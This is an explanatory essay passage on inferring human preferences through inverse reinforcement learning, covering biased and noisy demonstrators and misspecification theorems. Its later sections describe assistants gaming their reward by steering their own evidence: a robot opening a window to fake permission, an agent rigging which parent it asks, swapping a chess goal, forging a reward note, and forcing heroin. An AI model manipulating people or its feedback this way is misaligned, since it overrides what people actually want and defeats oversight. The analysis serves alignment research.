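A bias can make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their route doesn't show their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more, but a system can only learn from this route if it knows the person is an optimist.

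These methods can only find biases that the designers included in the model. If the designers didn't think of tiredness, the robot will attribute its effects to something else.

### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn demonstrators' biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. Their twelve simulated demonstrators moved around random 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting, and the other six were noisy versions of these.

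Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed a further assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two. In the first version, they gave the network the demonstrator's rewards for 7,000 grids, so that it could learn the planner and then infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the network started by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by acting on the inferred rewards.

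| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy version of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network learns planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network learns both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network learns both, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
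| Exact planner, no learning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The network with no starting point shows the impossibility result in practice. On new maps it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimal, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. So a system can predict a person's behaviour well and still fail to infer what the person wants.

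Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from a neural network's inexact planning far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best every time. But ignoring noise was a much worse mistake than ignoring bias in these tests. For the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 48%, while the network with known rewards averaged 92%.

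*Supervised Reward Inference* also learns a model of behaviour from cases with known rewards. Such cases are hard to find for real people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the 2019 paper, suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, so the experimenter knows the reward. That could work for laboratory games, but someone who plans well for lottery tickets may not plan the same way about their desk. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

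### How much error a human model can tolerate

By the time of the interview with Filan, Shah had mostly accepted the Boltzmann-rational model. On this view, a human model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions higher probabilities, and the details matter less. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove something close to this. They consider a system that assumes Boltzmann-rationality and has unlimited data on a person who takes every action at least occasionally. The system is certain to infer a reward with the right best policies if, and only if, the person always takes the best actions more often than any others. It doesn't matter how often the person makes mistakes, or which ones. The system is certain to rank all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, although it can assume the wrong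 positive β. A system that assumes the person is perfectly optimal has no such tolerance for departures from its assumption.

Occasional mistakes are therefore harmless in the long run, but habitual ones are not. Suppose a T gets round to clearing the desk on 35 evenings out of 100. With β = 1, each cleared evening multiplies the odds of T by 6.1 and each skipped evening multiplies the odds of D by 3.3. After the 100 evenings, the robot favours D by more than 500,000 to 1. (In the theorem, the dividing line for two actions is 50%. Here it is about 40%, because the robot only has to choose between T and D, and D would hardly ever clear the desk.)

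Skalse and Abate also find that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that even if the assumed discount factor is off by a tiny amount, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

Potential shaping shows why. In the earlier example, the bonus for shelving a cup (0.9h) and the later penalties (0.1h per step) cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so a robot that assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the person's reward includes them. If the true factor is 0.91, the bonus and penalties add up to about −0.11h. That is only −0.56 for h = 5, but −556 for h = 5,000, which outweighs everything else the person cares about.

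But nobody's reward function gives 4,500 points for shelving a cup, followed by an endless series of fines. A sensible prior over preferences would also be useful for excluding such rewards, which turn a small modelling error into a large mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that a smaller set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided it still contains the true one.

Skalse and Abate also show that small changes in behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Consider an owner who values a clear desk at 0.01 more than a messy one. With β = 1, this owner clears it 50.25% of the time, and an owner with the opposite preference clears it 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequency reverses the inferred preference. Their error measure puts all rewards on the same scale first,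 so it counts this as a complete reversal, even though the owner loses only 0.01. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but it is still a concern because someone who cares a great deal and acts carelessly can behave in the same nearly random way.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions, they prove that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model is worth the effort. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have.

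Recent work relaxes particular assumptions:

- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as that nearby reward would. A wrong β only rescales the reward, though that still matters when a robot weighs T's losses against D's.
- *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the replies that people are judging. If a reply is likely to trigger a bias, a low β makes the judgement count for less.
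- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time.

None of this helps the robot when its owner is the T who clears the desk one evening in three. D's reward best explains this owner's behaviour, and it isn't close to T's.

### Whether an assistant would steer its own inference

An assistant also affects the person it is learning from, and so affects its own evidence. In Armstrong's example, people normally say no if an assistant asks whether they want heroin, but normally say yes if it asks after giving them some. An assistant that takes requests at face value could force heroin on someone and then have an easy preference to satisfy when they ask for more.

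Whether the assistant has any incentive to do this depends on how its designers compute its reward. Suppose the robot in the study can open a window, letting a gust blow the papers off the desk. Any owner, T or D, then picks up the papers and files them.

In the three-step scheme, the candidate and its z stay fixed throughout each training episode. Opening the window can't change z or the scoring, so the robot gains nothing by it. After deployment, the robot's actions may still influence the separate system that estimates z, but training never rewarded it for that. If the designers instead let z change with the estimates during an episode but kept scoring the robot by T's rewards, the robot would gain by keeping the estimate at T.

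The robot does have an incentive to open the window if the designers instead score it by the preference that a fixed estimator infers from the owner's behaviour. Suppose the estimator uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, counts any filing of papers as tidying the desk, and ignores the window. After three gusts, it gives T a probability of 0.997, and clearing the desk scores 9.91. A robot that leaves the window shut can't average more than 9.2, because 40% of owners are D and the best possible result for them is 8. Training therefore teaches the robot to open the window, and a more capable robot would only learn to do so sooner. The average true reward is −2, because the robot clears every desk.

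In the third arrangement, which assistance games use, the designers draw the true preference from the prior, hide it from the robot, and score the robot by it. Opening the window and clearing the desk now scores −2. The robot also can't use the gust to tell T from D, because both react to it in the same way.

This holds for any action a, whatever the robot observes afterwards (o):

sum over o of P(o | a) × P(θ | o, a) = sum over o of P(θ, o | a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

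The last step is valid because chance picks θ before the robot acts. The robot can choose how much to learn, but it can't expect any action to push its beliefs in a particular direction, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. For example, if it watches the owner tidy once, the probability of D has a 0.514 chance of rising to 0.686 and a 0.486 chance of falling to 0.098, so its expected value stays at 0.4. The fixed estimator breaks this rule because one gust always lowers the probability of D from 0.4 to 0.098.

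*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward it expects to learn. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to want, where banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

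They trained agents on a small grid version of this, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When the parents disagreed, the agent walked to the mother to collect an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went for the money. It calculated a reward of 4.9 for this, because without an answer it still gave banking a probability of one half, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1.

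An agent can still manipulate its reward when the average is conserved. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent now has to lose, which is much easier. To prevent this, the reward has to depend only on facts that the agent can't affect, such as a true preference drawn in advance.

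Armstrong and colleagues show how to give other learning processes the same property. If designers reward an agent according to a note that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The designers can remove the incentive to forge it by using the note that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. They must define all this precisely in advance, and if people can still modify the learning process later, it is almost certainly riggable.

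A system that learns from a person's feedback while working for them comes close to the second arrangement, because it can gain by changing the feedback. One participant in a forum discussion with Armstrong doubted that anybody would build the second arrangement, since designers would naturally treat preferences as fixed and behaviour as evidence of them. That may be true of designers who write down a Bayesian model.

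### When the model of the person is false

In a later exchange, Rohin Shah used conservation of expected evidence to argue that the best policy for an assistance game never rigs its own learning, but accepted that this policy could still do harm. An assistant with a false model of humans might give someone heroin to check whether they like it, conclude from their reaction that they love it, and keep supplying it.

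Armstrong replied that correct Bayesian reasoning can lead to the same behaviour as rigging. Suppose the assistant assumes that people know their own reward functions, and it can predict what a person would say about heroin both before and after being given some. It then needs a reward function that explains both answers, such as "no heroin if you ask me first, but heroin if you have already given me some". Forcing heroin on the person becomes a good way to satisfy this reward function. Someone else pointed out that in a cooperative game the person can object. Armstrong thought this would make little difference with a very capable assistant, which could predict the objection and would already have inferred a reward function that accounts for it. Shah agreed that a false model of the human leads to trouble, and said the argument had only been about rigging.

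The study shows that they are both right. Suppose the designers use the third arrangement and train the robot with simulated owners, but their simulated D never touches the papers, even after a gust. In the simulation, opening the window perfectly distinguishes the two types, since T files the papers and D leaves them on the floor. Opening the window carries no penalty, so its average reward is 9.2, compared with 8.2 for asking the owner, and the robot learns to open the window. Real owners of both types file the papers, so the robot becomes certain of T and clears every desk, for an average reward of −2. After the gust, the probability of T still averages 0.6 across simulated owners, as the rule requires, but it is always 1 across real owners.

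The result is as bad as with the fixed estimator but easier to repair, because the designers don't need to know exactly how D reacts to a gust. If a share q of the simulated D owners also file the papers, filing raises the probability of T only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4q). The robot prefers clearing the desk to sparing it only when this probability is above 0.875, so it stops treating filing as permission once q is above about 0.21. Training with several kinds of owner is one way to put a joint prior into practice, but the designers still have to realise that owners might react differently to a gust.

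A better human model doesn't help when the preference itself changes. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an assistant to suggest trying one but not to force heroin on anyone, yet in both cases the person later wants what they used to refuse. An assistance game has one reward parameter θ for the whole episode, so it can't represent this change, let alone distinguish a good change from a bad one. Shah agreed that assistance games don't come close to addressing this.
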